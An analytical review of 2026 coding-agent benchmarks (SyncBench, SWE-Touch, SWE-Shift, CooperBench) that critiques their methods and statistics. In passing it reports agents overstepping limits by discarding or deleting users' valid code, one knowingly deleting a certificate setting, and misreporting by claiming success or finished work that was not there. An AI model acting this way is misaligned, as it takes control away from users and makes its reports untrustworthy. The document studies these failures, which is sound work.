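All seven models solved more instances when they could ask a collaborator questions, but the gains were small, from 0.33 to 5.52 percentage points. DeepSeek solved one more instance, Claude ten and GPT-4o twelve. Claude's gain could easily be chance, given only 181 instances. The improvement across all seven models is better evidence, because it would happen only about once in 128 times if the collaborator made no difference and each model was equally likely to do better or worse.

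Asking questions seems to have helped agents find the fault more than repair it. With the collaborator, GPT-4o named the right function in 104 of the 300 instances, up from 28, but the number it solved rose only from 12 to 24. The set-up may have contributed to this. In some runs, the instructions included an example question that asked for the name and location of the responsible function. An agent that copied it would learn where to look but not how to fix the code, because the collaborator answered only what the agent asked.

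The collaborator also sometimes failed to help. The paper's example of a successful collaborative recovery is a GPT-4o run on Scrapy, a library for collecting data from websites. The agent asked where a missing function was or should be defined, and the collaborator replied that it was unsure. The agent then searched the project, tried several repairs and succeeded on turn 19. The run still counts as collaborative because the agent could ask for help.

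#### How often agents asked

Guo and colleagues conclude that the models had little willingness to collaborate, since even Claude, which asked the most, spent only 4.86% of its turns on questions. But Claude used about 25 turns per instance, so it asked about 1.2 questions each time, which is more than the percentage suggests. One good question may be enough when the collaborator knows the whole solution. The conclusion fits DeepSeek better, since it spent 1.21% of its turns on questions, or about one question for every three instances.

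The paper also reports that models more willing to ask questions tended to succeed more often. Much of this correlation comes from Claude, which ranked first on both measures. DeepSeek asked least but solved almost twice as many instances alone as GPT-4o did. With only seven models, general ability could explain the whole pattern, because a stronger model may be better both at repairing code and at recognizing when a question would help.

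The claim that help matters more in difficult projects has a similar problem. On average across the models, the collaborator raised success from 0.88% to 4.70% on the documentation tool Sphinx, where agents did worst, and lowered it from 33.33% to 22.22% on the speech-recognition system Whisper, where they did best. But Whisper supplied only three of the 300 instances, far too few to support a comparison.

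#### Full instructions

A separate experiment tested how many of the repairs a weak model could make if it had all the information it needed. GPT-4o, which knew the solution, wrote complete instructions for GPT-4o mini, which then had a single turn to carry them out. GPT-4o mini solved 86.33% of the instances this way, compared with 5.32% when it had to explore the project and decide what to ask.

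The paper goes too far in treating the difference as a sign of untapped potential for collaboration, because the instructions told the model how to complete the repair, while the collaborator in the main test answered one narrow question at a time. Better questions might have narrowed the difference, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) uses a more limited form of help for two agents working in the same repository. Each agent receives its partner's requirement word for word, with an instruction to solve both requirements together, so it knows its partner's goal but doesn't receive a solution. This is closer to what a colleague could tell it in ordinary work, before either has finished.

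#### When and what agents asked

In successful runs, agents asked between 86% and 100% of their questions in the first half of the recovery time, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 98% in failed runs. They also asked questions 10.5 turns earlier on average, and submitted solutions 2.8 turns later, than in failed runs. Guo and colleagues infer that agents do better if they explore and ask early and submit a solution only when they understand the problem.

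The advice is sensible, but the ten-turn difference may partly result from the rules, because a run ends when the agent succeeds. A run that succeeds in turn 12 cannot contain a question in turn 20. Some models also had very few successes to analyse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved only four instances with the collaborator.

The finding about question quality is circular. The paper reports that agents with a larger share of high-quality questions did better, but it rates a question as high-quality if it led to a successful recovery and low-quality if the recovery failed. This rating can have little to do with the question itself. In one example, an agent asked in its first turn which function was out of sync and where it was, and the collaborator told it both. The paper lists this exchange as low-quality, along with a later question in which the agent asked for the location again.

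### Deadlines, budgets and prices

Guo and colleagues also tested whether agents adapt to limited time and money. When they raised the starting balance from $1,000 to $3,000, success rates changed by between −0.66 and +1.67 percentage points, and the share of turns spent on questions rose by at most about one point. Halving or doubling the price of a question changed that share by less than half a point. They conclude that language-model agents have little awareness of their resources.

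This conclusion rests on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the two weakest models in the study. They solved so few instances that a change in strategy would hardly show in their success rates. Other results did change with the budget. For example, with $3,000, Llama 3.1 70B working alone named the right file in 25.33% of instances, up from 8.33%. However, money was a constraint for both models. Working alone, they spent at least 90% of the original balance on average, so an agent that planned ahead would have had a reason to change its behaviour when the budget or the prices changed.

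The accounting may have blurred the result further, since an agent can't manage a budget well if it doesn't know what it will be charged for. In the Scrapy run, the system charged GPT-4o for eight submissions, but only three of those messages proposed a solution. The other five reported what the agent had found or planned to do next, which should have been free.

When the turn limit was raised from 30 to 50, Llama 3.1 70B working alone solved 22 instances instead of 8, while Llama 3.1 8B still solved under 1% of instances. Both models used nearly all of their 30 turns in the standard test, so the limit cut off many runs. For the larger model, at least, the standard score partly reflects the turn limit.

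### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published SyncBench scores for newer models. The results above can't show how well current agents would reconstruct an outdated function, or whether they would still gain from asking.

*Async-RBench* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, on a related problem. A main agent relies on subagents for parts of a task and keeps working while their results arrive one at a time, sometimes late, stale or conflicting. Each model attempts 200 tasks three times under these conditions and three times with all the results delivered together at the end. Unlike SyncBench, the benchmark covers outdated information that reaches an agent while it works, but its scores don't measure how well newer models do on SyncBench's repair tasks. *SWE-Touch* is closer to SyncBench because its agents also repair code, but the code changes while they are working on it.

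## SWE-Touch: code changed while the agent is working

SWE-Touch (Tan et al., August 2026) measured how many repair tasks nine models solved with and without deliberately wrong edits from a simulated user. Tan and colleagues justify the set-up by noting that users often edit code during real sessions with agents (in 59% of the sessions in one dataset, by their count).

The 200 tasks in the main test are a random sample from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of real bug reports from Python projects. Each comes with a known fix and tests that check the repair. About half the tasks (101) come from the web framework Django.

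### Writing an edit that conflicts with the repair

The researchers prepared each task in three steps:

1. **Find the critical code.** GPT 5.5, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 each attempted the task alone. The researchers then looked for lines that all of these runs had changed or, failing that, had read. This worked for 198 tasks, and for the other two they used the location of the known fix.
2. **Write the edit.** A separate agent running GPT 5.5 received the bug report, the critical code, the known fix and the tests. It wrote a small change of the kind a confident developer with a mistaken idea of the code might make. The edits average seven changed lines, compared with 13 for the known fixes.
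3. **Check the edit.** The tests have to fail with the edit alone, pass with the known fix alone, and fail with the two together.

The last condition in the check is meant to stop an agent from succeeding by making the right repair and ignoring the edit. Only 150 edits passed the whole check. In another 42 tasks, the known fix no longer applied cleanly after the edit, so it is unclear whether a correct repair would work alongside the edit. The researchers found no usable edit for the remaining eight tasks, so the agent received only messages.

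One Django task illustrates such a conflict. When Django renames a certain kind of database record, it saves the new name to the default database even if the record belongs in a different one. The correct fix adds `using=db` to the line that saves the record. The user's edit, a few lines above, makes the function stop early for any record outside the default database, so the fixed line never runs for the records that need it.

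### How the edit reaches the agent

The first time the agent reads or changes the critical code, the system inserts the edit and sends a user message written by GPT-4o. It does so again when the agent returns to that code, up to three times in all. The edit stays the same, but the messages become firmer. The user first asks the agent to continue from the edit, then claims to have already checked the code, and finally insists that the agent stop reverting or rewriting it.

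In 82% of runs, the system inserted the edit all three times. In 6.4%, it never changed the code, for instance because the agent did not reach it. The results still include the runs with no edits, so the reported losses slightly understate the edits' effect.

The agent's reading of the code can trigger the user's edit, so what it has read may be out of date immediately. In the Django task, GLM 5.1 identified line 27 as the faulty line, which was correct until the user's edit added four lines above it. GLM repaired the faulty line. After the second message, it printed the whole file, including the user's check, but it left the check in place and the run failed. GLM had solved the same task without the interference.

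### Results for nine models

Each model attempted the 200 tasks three times alone and three times with the user's edits. The last column gives the share of tasks that a model solved in most of its solo runs and still solved in most of its runs with the edits.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with user edits | Change in points | Solo successes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 | 96.0% |
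| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 | 95.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 | 78.1% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 | 78.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 | 81.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 | 60.8% |

The average loss is 7.7 points, but for the two strongest models the loss is not much larger than the variation between runs. GPT 5.5 lost eight tasks that it had solved alone and gained seven others, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 47 and gained nine. The nine models together lost 215 tasks and gained 71. Agents rarely solve the same set of tasks in two runs, so some of the losses would probably have occurred without any edit.

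The interference also changed the ranking. MiniMax M2.7 fell from third place to eighth, while GLM 5.1 rose from seventh to fourth. Fewer than four points separate third place from seventh in the solo results, so small changes in score can reorder those models, but MiniMax M2.7 lost too many points for that to explain its fall.

GPT 5.5 may have had an advantage because it also wrote the edits and might recognize its own kind of mistake. Claude did almost as well without that advantage, although it used 38% more tokens than when it worked alone. Claude often discarded the user's edit with a Git command and rewrote the code, after which the system could no longer insert the edit. Claude encountered fewer edits than the other models only because it had already dealt with the earlier ones.

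### Longer tasks

Claude and GPT 5.5 handled the changes less reliably on longer tasks. Tan and colleagues took 25 tasks from each of two harder benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE, and ran every model twice per condition. The known fixes change an average of 361 lines in SWE-Bench Pro and 730 in DeepSWE. In projects of this size, an agent may never touch the code chosen for editing, so the team made three different edits, one each after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps the same model had taken when working alone.

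The average loss was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. Claude and GPT 5.5 lost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro, but on DeepSWE Claude fell from 56% to 46% and GPT 5.5 from 64% to 56%. Those drops are weak evidence because they represent only five and four runs out of 50. The small average loss on DeepSWE is also a poor measure of robustness, because five of the nine models solved less than 5% of the tasks when working alone, so their scores could barely fall.

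Claude and GPT 5.5 lost about twice as much on DeepSWE with one edit as with three. The paper suggests that repeated edits draw a strong model's attention to where the conflict is. With so few runs, chance could also explain the difference.

### Messages, silent edits and helpful edits

An agent might fail because the user's messages or the changed code mislead it, or because any interruption disrupts its work. Tan and colleagues separated the first two explanations by running four models with only the messages, with only the edits, and with both. The table shows the change in points from each model's solo result.

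| Model | Messages only | Silent edits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| Average | +0.9 | −4.3 | −4.6 |

Messages alone did not consistently lower scores, so interruption or insistent wording is unlikely to be the cause of the losses. Silent edits lowered scores almost as much as edits and messages together. However, each figure comes from a single run of 200 tasks, where one point is only two tasks, so most of the differences could be due to chance. MiniMax M2.7 also accounts for more than half of the average loss from silent edits. Its score fell by 12 points with either one or three edits accompanied by messages, and by 16.5 points with five.

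Another control tested whether agents cope badly with any outside change by making the user's edit a correct but incomplete step towards the known fix. Across seven models and three runs each, these helpful edits lowered the resolve rate by 0.1 points on average, while the conflicting edits lowered it by 7.2 points for the same models.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because a helpful edit arrived only once, after the agent had already changed the code, while a conflicting edit could arrive three times. Still, the mere presence of someone else's code is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The control can't show whether agents noticed the helpful edits, because an agent that overlooked one could still complete the repair.

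### What happened in the failed runs

Tan and colleagues also audited 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the user's edits after solving it alone. GPT 5.5 classified each failure in two separate calls, and a third call settled disagreements. The first two calls agreed in 93.9% of cases. This shows that the labels are consistent, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct, because the same model produced both sets.

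In 63.3% of the audited runs, the conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent had replaced it with code that was also wrong, and in 11.6% it had corrected only part of the affected code. Another 5.5% failed because of changes elsewhere in the project.

The models failed in different ways. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro kept the conflicting code in more than 70% of their audited failures. Claude kept it in only 17.2% and replaced it incorrectly in 37.9%. Overall, Claude revised or removed the user's edit in 79.3% of its failures, compared with 52.6% for GPT 5.5 and 18.0% for MiniMax M2.7. Claude's percentages are consistent with a small sample of 29 audited failures.

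Models that revised the edit more often tended to lose fewer points. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they match exactly, was 0.80 across the nine models. This doesn't establish that revising the edit prevents the loss, because a more capable model may be better both at spotting a bad edit and at completing the repair. The revision rates also come only from failed runs, so they leave out every case in which an agent removed the edit and succeeded.

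In a smaller sample of 90 runs, which included successes, agents acted against the user's last edit in 64 runs, and 18 of those still failed.

### Deferring to the user or failing to notice

Tan and colleagues attribute the failures to the agent's limited awareness of the changing project, but an agent that knows exactly what is in the file may still keep the user's code because the user told it to.

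Respect for a user's changes is also something developers ask of agents. The instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, in a copy published by Tech Dev Notes, forbid it to revert changes it did not make unless explicitly asked. The opposite habit causes trouble too. In *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that Codex undoes any change someone makes to the project while it is working. (SWE-Touch ran every model in a different tool, Mini-SWE-Agent, so the Codex instructions did not affect its results.)

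In two of the published runs, agents left the user's edit in place in different ways. In a task from the astronomy library Astropy, GPT 5.5 inspected the edit and said it would build on it without accidentally reverting anything. In a Django task about web forms, Claude took the messages for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent reads. It ignored them and wrote the correct fix, but left three copies of the user's code just below it in the file. Claude then checked its work and reported success because it mistook the effect of that code for the intended behaviour. Both runs would count as keeping the conflict under the audit's definitions, although only GPT 5.5 deferred to the user.

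The silent edits help to separate the two explanations because they come with no message for the agent to obey. On average, they lowered performance by nearly the same amount as edits with messages, so obedience to the user's words probably explains little of the loss. But the agents may still have noticed the changed code. An agent may reread the file and not question the added lines because it takes them for part of the original project. It may also examine them and wrongly conclude that they are correct. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to record whether the agent displayed the changed lines after each silent edit, and what it then did about them.

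Other experiments isolate one cause or the other more cleanly. The web-shop agent described by Liu and colleagues had no user to defer to and answered wrongly because its information was old. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that could see correct work and the evidence for it when a message falsely blamed that work for a later problem. One agent recognized that deleting a certificate setting would shut off a site's secure connections, and deleted it anyway. MiniMax M2.7 damaged correct work in 60% of its runs, the highest rate of the 14 models tested. This tendency to give in may have contributed to its poor result on SWE-Touch, although it lost 9.5 points there even when no user said anything.

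Small changes in instructions can also shift which source an agent follows. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects whose instruction file for agents contradicted the existing code. Adding one sentence raised the share of Claude Code's choices that followed the code from 7.5% to 94.4%, and Codex's share from 0.8% to 88.3%. Such a large effect suggests that the agents could already find the relevant code but had been giving the instructions priority. The sentence may also have prompted them to look for conflicts they would otherwise have missed.

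### Newer models and edits that should stay

SWE-Touch never penalizes an agent for discarding a user's good work. An agent that deleted every outside change and then made the right repair would score well, even on the tasks with helpful edits. There seem to be no SWE-Touch results for models newer than the nine in the original study. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026), a related benchmark, covers newer models and tests whether they preserve valid changes. It saves each agent's state partway through a task and continues from it twice, once undisturbed and once with a change to the code, the tools, the goal or the available information.

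All 17 systems did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01% to 18.33%. These drops are not comparable with SWE-Touch's 7.7 points because agents had to pass extra checks after a change, such as having looked at the current state before their first edit. Failing any one check meant failing the run.

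The ten scenarios closest to SWE-Touch reverse its premise. A user adds valid code where the agent is working, and the agent has to keep that code while finishing the task. Newer models did comparatively well. Kimi K3 succeeded both with and without the change in 63.5% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 60.8%.

Agents still removed valid work elsewhere. In one Django task, a collaborator added a function that controls when database changes may be combined. GPT-5.6 Sol used the function at first but later deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, so a benchmark that ran only those would have recorded a success.

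In another experiment with five systems, Huang and colleagues first told the agents that something had changed, then also gave them a way to refresh their view of the current state, and finally deleted the conversation from before the change. The deletion brought the largest gain in four of the five systems. That fits the idea that old readings continue to influence an agent even after it has learned of a change. But deleting the earlier conversation also saves tokens, and the agents had a fixed token budget, so part of the gain may come from having more tokens left for the task.

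## CooperBench: two agents changing one codebase

In CooperBench, two agents work on the same codebase at the same time, and each has to cope with whatever the other does. In SyncBench and SWE-Touch, by contrast, one agent faces a change that the researchers prepared. Khatua and colleagues released CooperBench in January 2026 and presented a revised version at the COLM conference in October. Each agent builds its own feature in its own copy of the code and can't open the other's files, so it depends on messages to know what its partner is doing.

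### How a task works

The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries, written in Python, TypeScript, Go or Rust. Each task is a pair of features to add to the same version of a library. An agent can build either feature without the other, but the two affect overlapping or neighbouring code. In one task, from the template engine Jinja, both agents need to add an option to the header of `groupby`, a function that sorts items into groups. One option controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups, and the other reverses the order of the groups.

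A run has four stages:

1. Each agent receives a description of its own feature, a plan for building it and a separate workspace with its own branch.
2. The agents work simultaneously. They can send each other messages, which appear automatically in the recipient's context.
3. The benchmark merges the two branches with Git. If the merged code fails, it tries a "union" merge, which keeps both sides of every textual conflict. If that fails too, a small language model trained for the purpose tidies up the conflicts.
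4. The tests for both features run on the merged code, and the task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

For the solo baseline, one agent builds both features in a single workspace.

The features are small, with reference solutions that change an average of 52 lines in 1.4 files, so coding skill should rarely be the obstacle. The tasks are less varied than their number suggests. They combine only 199 features across about 30 starting versions of the libraries, and two libraries, Jinja and Click, supply 250 of the 652 pairs. A flaw in one feature's description or tests can therefore affect up to 11 tasks.

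### Results for five models from 2025

Every model that Khatua and colleagues tested in the first version did worse in pairs than alone. The percentages below are calculated from the numbers of solved tasks in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved in pairs | Difference in points | Share of solo successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | −20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | −21.3 | 45% |
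| MiniMax M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | −22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 21.6% | 13.3% | −8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 6.3% | 4.6% | −1.7 | 27% |

Even models that were good at coding did worse in pairs than alone. MiniMax M2 solved far more tasks than Qwen3 Coder when each worked alone, but pairs of MiniMax M2 agents and pairs of Qwen3 Coder agents solved almost the same number.

#### 30% or 50%?

The abstract of the first version of the CooperBench paper reports an average coordination gap of 30%, while the body reports a gap of up to 50% for GPT-5, Claude and MiniMax. Both figures must be relative losses, since no model lost more than 22 percentage points.

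The 50% figure is easy to reproduce, since the three models solved 858 tasks alone and 442 in pairs, a loss of 48%. The 30% figure does not follow from the published counts. Across all five models, the loss is 46% if runs are weighted equally and 43% if models are weighted equally, and the researchers' own difficulty-adjusted calculation gives 41%. Khatua and colleagues' revised abstract reports a drop of "at least 30%", which is consistent with all of these. Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, uses the higher figure in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), saying that the best agents lose nearly half their capability in pairs.

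#### Difficulty and team size

The gap between solo agents and pairs was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination when a task is easy but not when it gets harder. However, they measured a task's difficulty by how many of the five models solved it alone. Solo agents solved none of the hardest tasks by this measure, so pairs couldn't do worse and the gap had to close. The narrower gap on easy tasks is better evidence for the explanation, because pairs could have done much worse than solo agents there.

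A smaller experiment, on a subset of 46 tasks, increased the number of agents. The success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks were evidently easy, since no model came close to 68.6% on the full benchmark.

If each extra agent brings an extra feature, some decline is inevitable because there are more features to get right. If every feature succeeds or fails independently, a 68.6% success rate for two features implies about 83% for each, which would give 57% for three features and 47% for four. If the trouble instead arises between pairs of agents, and each pair works together successfully 68.6% of the time, success would fall to 32% with three agents (three pairs) and 10% with four (six pairs). The actual results were well below the first set of predictions and above the second. Extra features alone therefore don't explain the decline,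 but adding an agent did less damage than the growing number of pairs would suggest.

### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. To test whether messaging helped, Khatua and colleagues also ran the benchmark without the message channel. With messages, most models produced significantly fewer textual conflicts, but their final success rates hardly changed. The table shows the share of tasks that passed all tests after an ordinary Git merge and after all three merging steps.

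| Model | Git merge, no messages | Git merge, messages | All steps, no messages | All steps, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 14.9% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 6.9% | 6.8% | 14.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 1.5% | 2.3% | 3.4% | 4.6% |

With Git's standard merge, messages improved results by 6.5 points for GPT-5 and 4.4 points for Claude. The advantage disappeared because the union merge and the small model repaired much the same conflicts in the runs without messages. The finding that communication doesn't help therefore depends partly on CooperBench's extra merging steps. In a project that uses only the standard merge, the same messages would have helped somewhat.

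They would not have solved the larger problem, though. Even with messages and all three merging steps, GPT-5 pairs failed 72% of the tasks.

#### Where to edit and what to build

Khatua and colleagues explain the remaining failures by distinguishing spatial from semantic coordination. Spatial coordination is agreement on where each agent will edit, such as which lines of which file. Semantic coordination is agreement on what the code will do, including names, default values and behaviour. Git can merge two branches cleanly with spatial coordination alone, but the tests check what the code does.

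In the `groupby` task, the new option `case_sensitive` had to be off by default, to match a similar function elsewhere in Jinja. The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and the order of insertions. They agreed that the second agent would put its option, `reverse`, directly after `case_sensitive`. To avoid a conflict, the second agent also wrote `case_sensitive` into its own version of the header, and it reported the default as on. Neither agent noticed the error, and the task failed.

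The researchers conclude that one message stating the exact default would have prevented the failure. That may be too optimistic, because the first agent had already mentioned the correct default and the second agent's report contradicted it. The conversation contained the necessary information, but someone also had to compare the two statements.

#### Planning early

When an agent's first message contained a plan, textual conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% when it did not. This is a correlation, because the researchers didn't control which agents planned first. Stronger models may be more likely to open with a plan, and tasks with an obvious division of work may make planning easier. The lower conflict rate also came without a matching rise in success.

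#### What the instructions asked for

Khatua and colleagues tried to improve coordination by rewriting the agents' instructions. They read failed runs, added a rule for each kind of mistake and repeated the process. The final instructions explain that the two branches will be merged, ask for exact file paths and line numbers, forbid placeholder comments for the partner's code and require a closing status report. All the results above were obtained with these instructions. They report that the rewriting brought only marginal gains and conclude that most errors come from a lack of coordination ability, not from the wording of the prompt.

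The agents' instructions weaken this conclusion. They cover preventing merge conflicts and dividing each file into separate line ranges, but not agreeing on names, defaults or behaviour. The two agents in the `groupby` task, whose messages were nearly all about line numbers and insertion order, were doing what their instructions emphasized. The experiment shows that agents don't reliably move from spatial to semantic coordination on their own, but it doesn't test how well they would do so when asked.

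According to Stanford HAI, the researchers expect little from better prompts and more from training that rewards successful cooperation. They also suggest regularly checking that the two agents' code fits together and finding ways to verify that an agent has done what it said it would. Other teams have since tried to raise CooperBench scores through training and rules for how the agents work.

### What went wrong in the failed runs

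Khatua and colleagues analysed the failures of all five models in two steps. GPT-5 first labelled the visible symptom in each failed run where the conversation showed evidence of a coordination problem. Human experts chose the same label in 48 of 50 sampled runs.

The most common symptom, at 33.2%, was that both agents built the same thing. In a task from Outlines, a library that controls the format of a language model's output, one agent was adding a pattern for GUIDs, a type of identifier. It warned its partner not to include the pattern in the partner's branch. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the GUID pattern, and did so. The partner's version lacked the curly braces that the first agent had specified. The merge kept that version, and the GUID tests failed.

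Incompatible designs came next, at 29.7%. The merge may then be clean but still lose part of the work. Repetitive messages (14.7%) and unanswered questions (8.7%) accounted for most of the rest.

Only 1.3% of the failures were labeled as one agent building on an outdated version of an interface, the label closest to the renamed function in `utils.py`. In the researchers' example, an agent working on Click, a library for command-line programs, told its partner that it had renamed `edit_file` to `edit_files` and that the function now accepted several files. The partner replied that it would continue from the code it could see, and its own branch still had `edit_file`. It therefore stayed out of sync even though it had been told about the change, and after the merge its code treated a list of files as a single name and crashed.

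Outdated beliefs may be more common among agents than that low figure suggests. CooperBench keeps the workspaces separate until the end, so an agent's own files never change without its knowledge. Only its beliefs about its partner's work can become outdated, and these failures are spread across several labels.

#### Causes in 50 failed runs

The researchers then read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by the three ways in which an agent can be wrong about its partner:

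- **Expectation (42%):** In another Outlines task, one agent announced that its new function would call `get_global_filters()`, which the partner was writing. The partner announced where it would insert its code. The first agent then carried on without allowing for that code, and the merge failed.
- **Commitment (32%):** One agent undertook to add two settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, and reported that both were in place. The merged code had only `fallback_processor`, and a test that used the other setting crashed.
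- **Communication (26%):** In the run where a question about the preferred approach went unanswered, each agent continued on its own assumptions.

These percentages represent 21, 16 and 13 runs, which are too few to be sure of the ranking. Assigning causes also takes more interpretation than labelling symptoms. The GUID case could be classed as an expectation failure, because the partner ignored a clear warning, or as a communication failure, because the agents never settled their disagreement.

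The researchers suggest that the expectation failures may result from training that teaches models to distrust claims they can't check. This caution is sensible when a user might be trying to mislead them, but an agent in CooperBench can check almost nothing its partner reports, so it may disregard accurate messages. This hypothesis fits only some of the failures. In the commitment cases, the partner's report was false, so trusting it more would not have helped.

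#### Coordination in successful runs

In some successful runs, agents coordinated in ways that were largely absent from the failures, although nobody had told them to. Khatua and colleagues describe three patterns:

- **Dividing roles:** In a Click task, one agent took the support for editing several files and asked its partner to build a separate feature without touching the code that runs the editor. The partner confirmed the boundary and said where it would work instead.
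- **Dividing the code:** In a task from LlamaIndex, a library for connecting language models to data, one agent claimed lines 68 to 84 of a file. The other promised not to edit them and to insert its function from line 85.
- **Negotiating:** Two agents both had to add a new class to the same Python library. One proposed two complete divisions of the work, each specifying who would write which class and who would update the shared list of exports. The other picked one.

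In each case one agent made a specific proposal and the other explicitly agreed. That probably helps, but the researchers call these patterns rare and don't report how much more often such runs succeeded. Dividing the lines of a file also achieves only spatial coordination, so it would not have helped with the default value in the `groupby` task.

### Does splitting the work lower success by itself?

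Two agents could do worse than one without ever misunderstanding each other. Suppose an agent understands a library in half of its runs and then completes any feature it is given, but misreads the library in the other half and completes nothing. Working alone, it passes the tests for both features in 50% of runs. If two such agents take one feature each, both features pass only when both agents understand the library, which happens in 25% of runs.

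GPT-5's fall from 48% to 28% is close to that, but how much of the fall the objection explains depends on why solo agents fail. In the example, one agent's luck decides both features, so they succeed or fail together. If the solo agent's chances on the two features were independent, giving one feature to a second agent would not lower the success rate. The rate would also stay the same if agents always solved the easy half of the tasks and never solved the hard half, because luck would not affect the results.

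In the revised version, Khatua and colleagues address this by looking only at pairs in which each agent can build its own feature alone. The best models still failed on about half of these pairs. If the agents could repeat their solo successes every time, none of these failures would be due to the chance that one agent would have failed at its own feature anyway.

But an agent that has solved a feature once may fail on it the next time. If each agent repeated its success 71% of the time, both would succeed in about half of the pairs (0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.50), even with no coordination failures. Strong models are probably more consistent than that. In SWE-Touch, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 kept at least 95% of their solo successes even with a user interfering. If each agent repeated its success 90% of the time, inconsistency alone would produce a 19% failure rate, and the remaining 31 percentage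 points would need another explanation.

The revised version also reports that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same restrictions, while agents solved 3 out of 10. Even if the comparison covered only ten tasks for each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 50 times. The human result shows that competent partners can succeed with only separate workspaces and a message channel.

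The human result is weaker evidence against the arithmetical objection, which the researchers intend it to rule out. If a pair succeeds 90% of the time, each person must be right at least 90% of the time, and people that reliable lose little when they split a job. Agents that are right less often lose more, even if they coordinate equally well. Separating the effect of individual reliability from that of coordination would also require solo results from the human developers.

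### Tasks with faulty descriptions

Some failures result from defects in the benchmark. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, checked whether the tests require anything that the feature descriptions don't mention, and found problems affecting 183 of the 652 pairs, or 28%. In one feature for tiktoken, OpenAI's library for splitting text into tokens, the description names an option `compress` but the tests call it `compression`. The description of an Outlines feature specifies support for two file formats, but the tests require a third. Du and colleagues consider the defect definite in 111 of the affected pairs. In most of the others, the description allows several readings but the tests accept only one.

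The joint solutions that Khatua and colleagues wrote prove that the tests can be passed, but not that the descriptions tell an agent how.

Du and colleagues did the audit while running their own system on the benchmark, and it had mostly failed on the pairs they excluded, so the exclusions raise its score. The exclusions have much less effect on the coordination gap. On the 183 excluded pairs, a single GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 51 times and two GPT-5.5 agents succeeded 52 times, so the faulty descriptions lowered both scores about equally and did not create the gap. The human success rate of nine in ten is somewhat puzzling if more than a quarter of the tasks have unclear or misleading descriptions. Those people probably worked on tasks with better descriptions.

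### How 2026 models do

The CooperBench project has released full results for GPT-5.5 in three arrangements. In the first, one agent builds both features. In the second, two equal partners build one feature each and can exchange code through Git. In the third, a lead agent works with another agent and combines the results. Du and colleagues recalculated the success rates with and without the faulty pairs.

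| Arrangement | All 652 pairs | 469 pairs without faults |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal partners with Git | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Lead and member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Two GPT-5.5 agents working together lost only about a tenth of the successes that one agent achieved alone, compared with 42% for GPT-5. With a lead, the two agents did better than one. Most of the coordination gap appeared to have closed within a few months.

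However, the scores may not be comparable. The documentation for CooperBench's current test software describes running each feature's tests on each agent's own code, whereas the original method ran them on the merged code. If the GPT-5.5 runs were scored the new way, agents could pass even if their code would conflict when merged. The GPT-5.5 agents also had Git, which let them see each other's work, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

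Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such improvement in a smaller test. On 47 pairs that Du and colleagues selected without regard to their own system's results, a single agent solved 26 and two agents working together solved 13, half as many. The leading models in the first version had drops as large. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few pairs, but the result is a reason not to treat the GPT-5.5 figures as typical of 2026 models.

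#### Too much synchronization

Access to the partner's code also led to a new kind of failure. In the project's own report on the GPT-5.5 runs (CooperBench, 2026), 32% of the results from partners with Git were identical patches. Both agents had pulled in each other's changes and ended up with the same code, which contained one feature but had lost the other. The revised paper by Khatua and colleagues also lists trouble with version control as one of the main ways cooperation fails.

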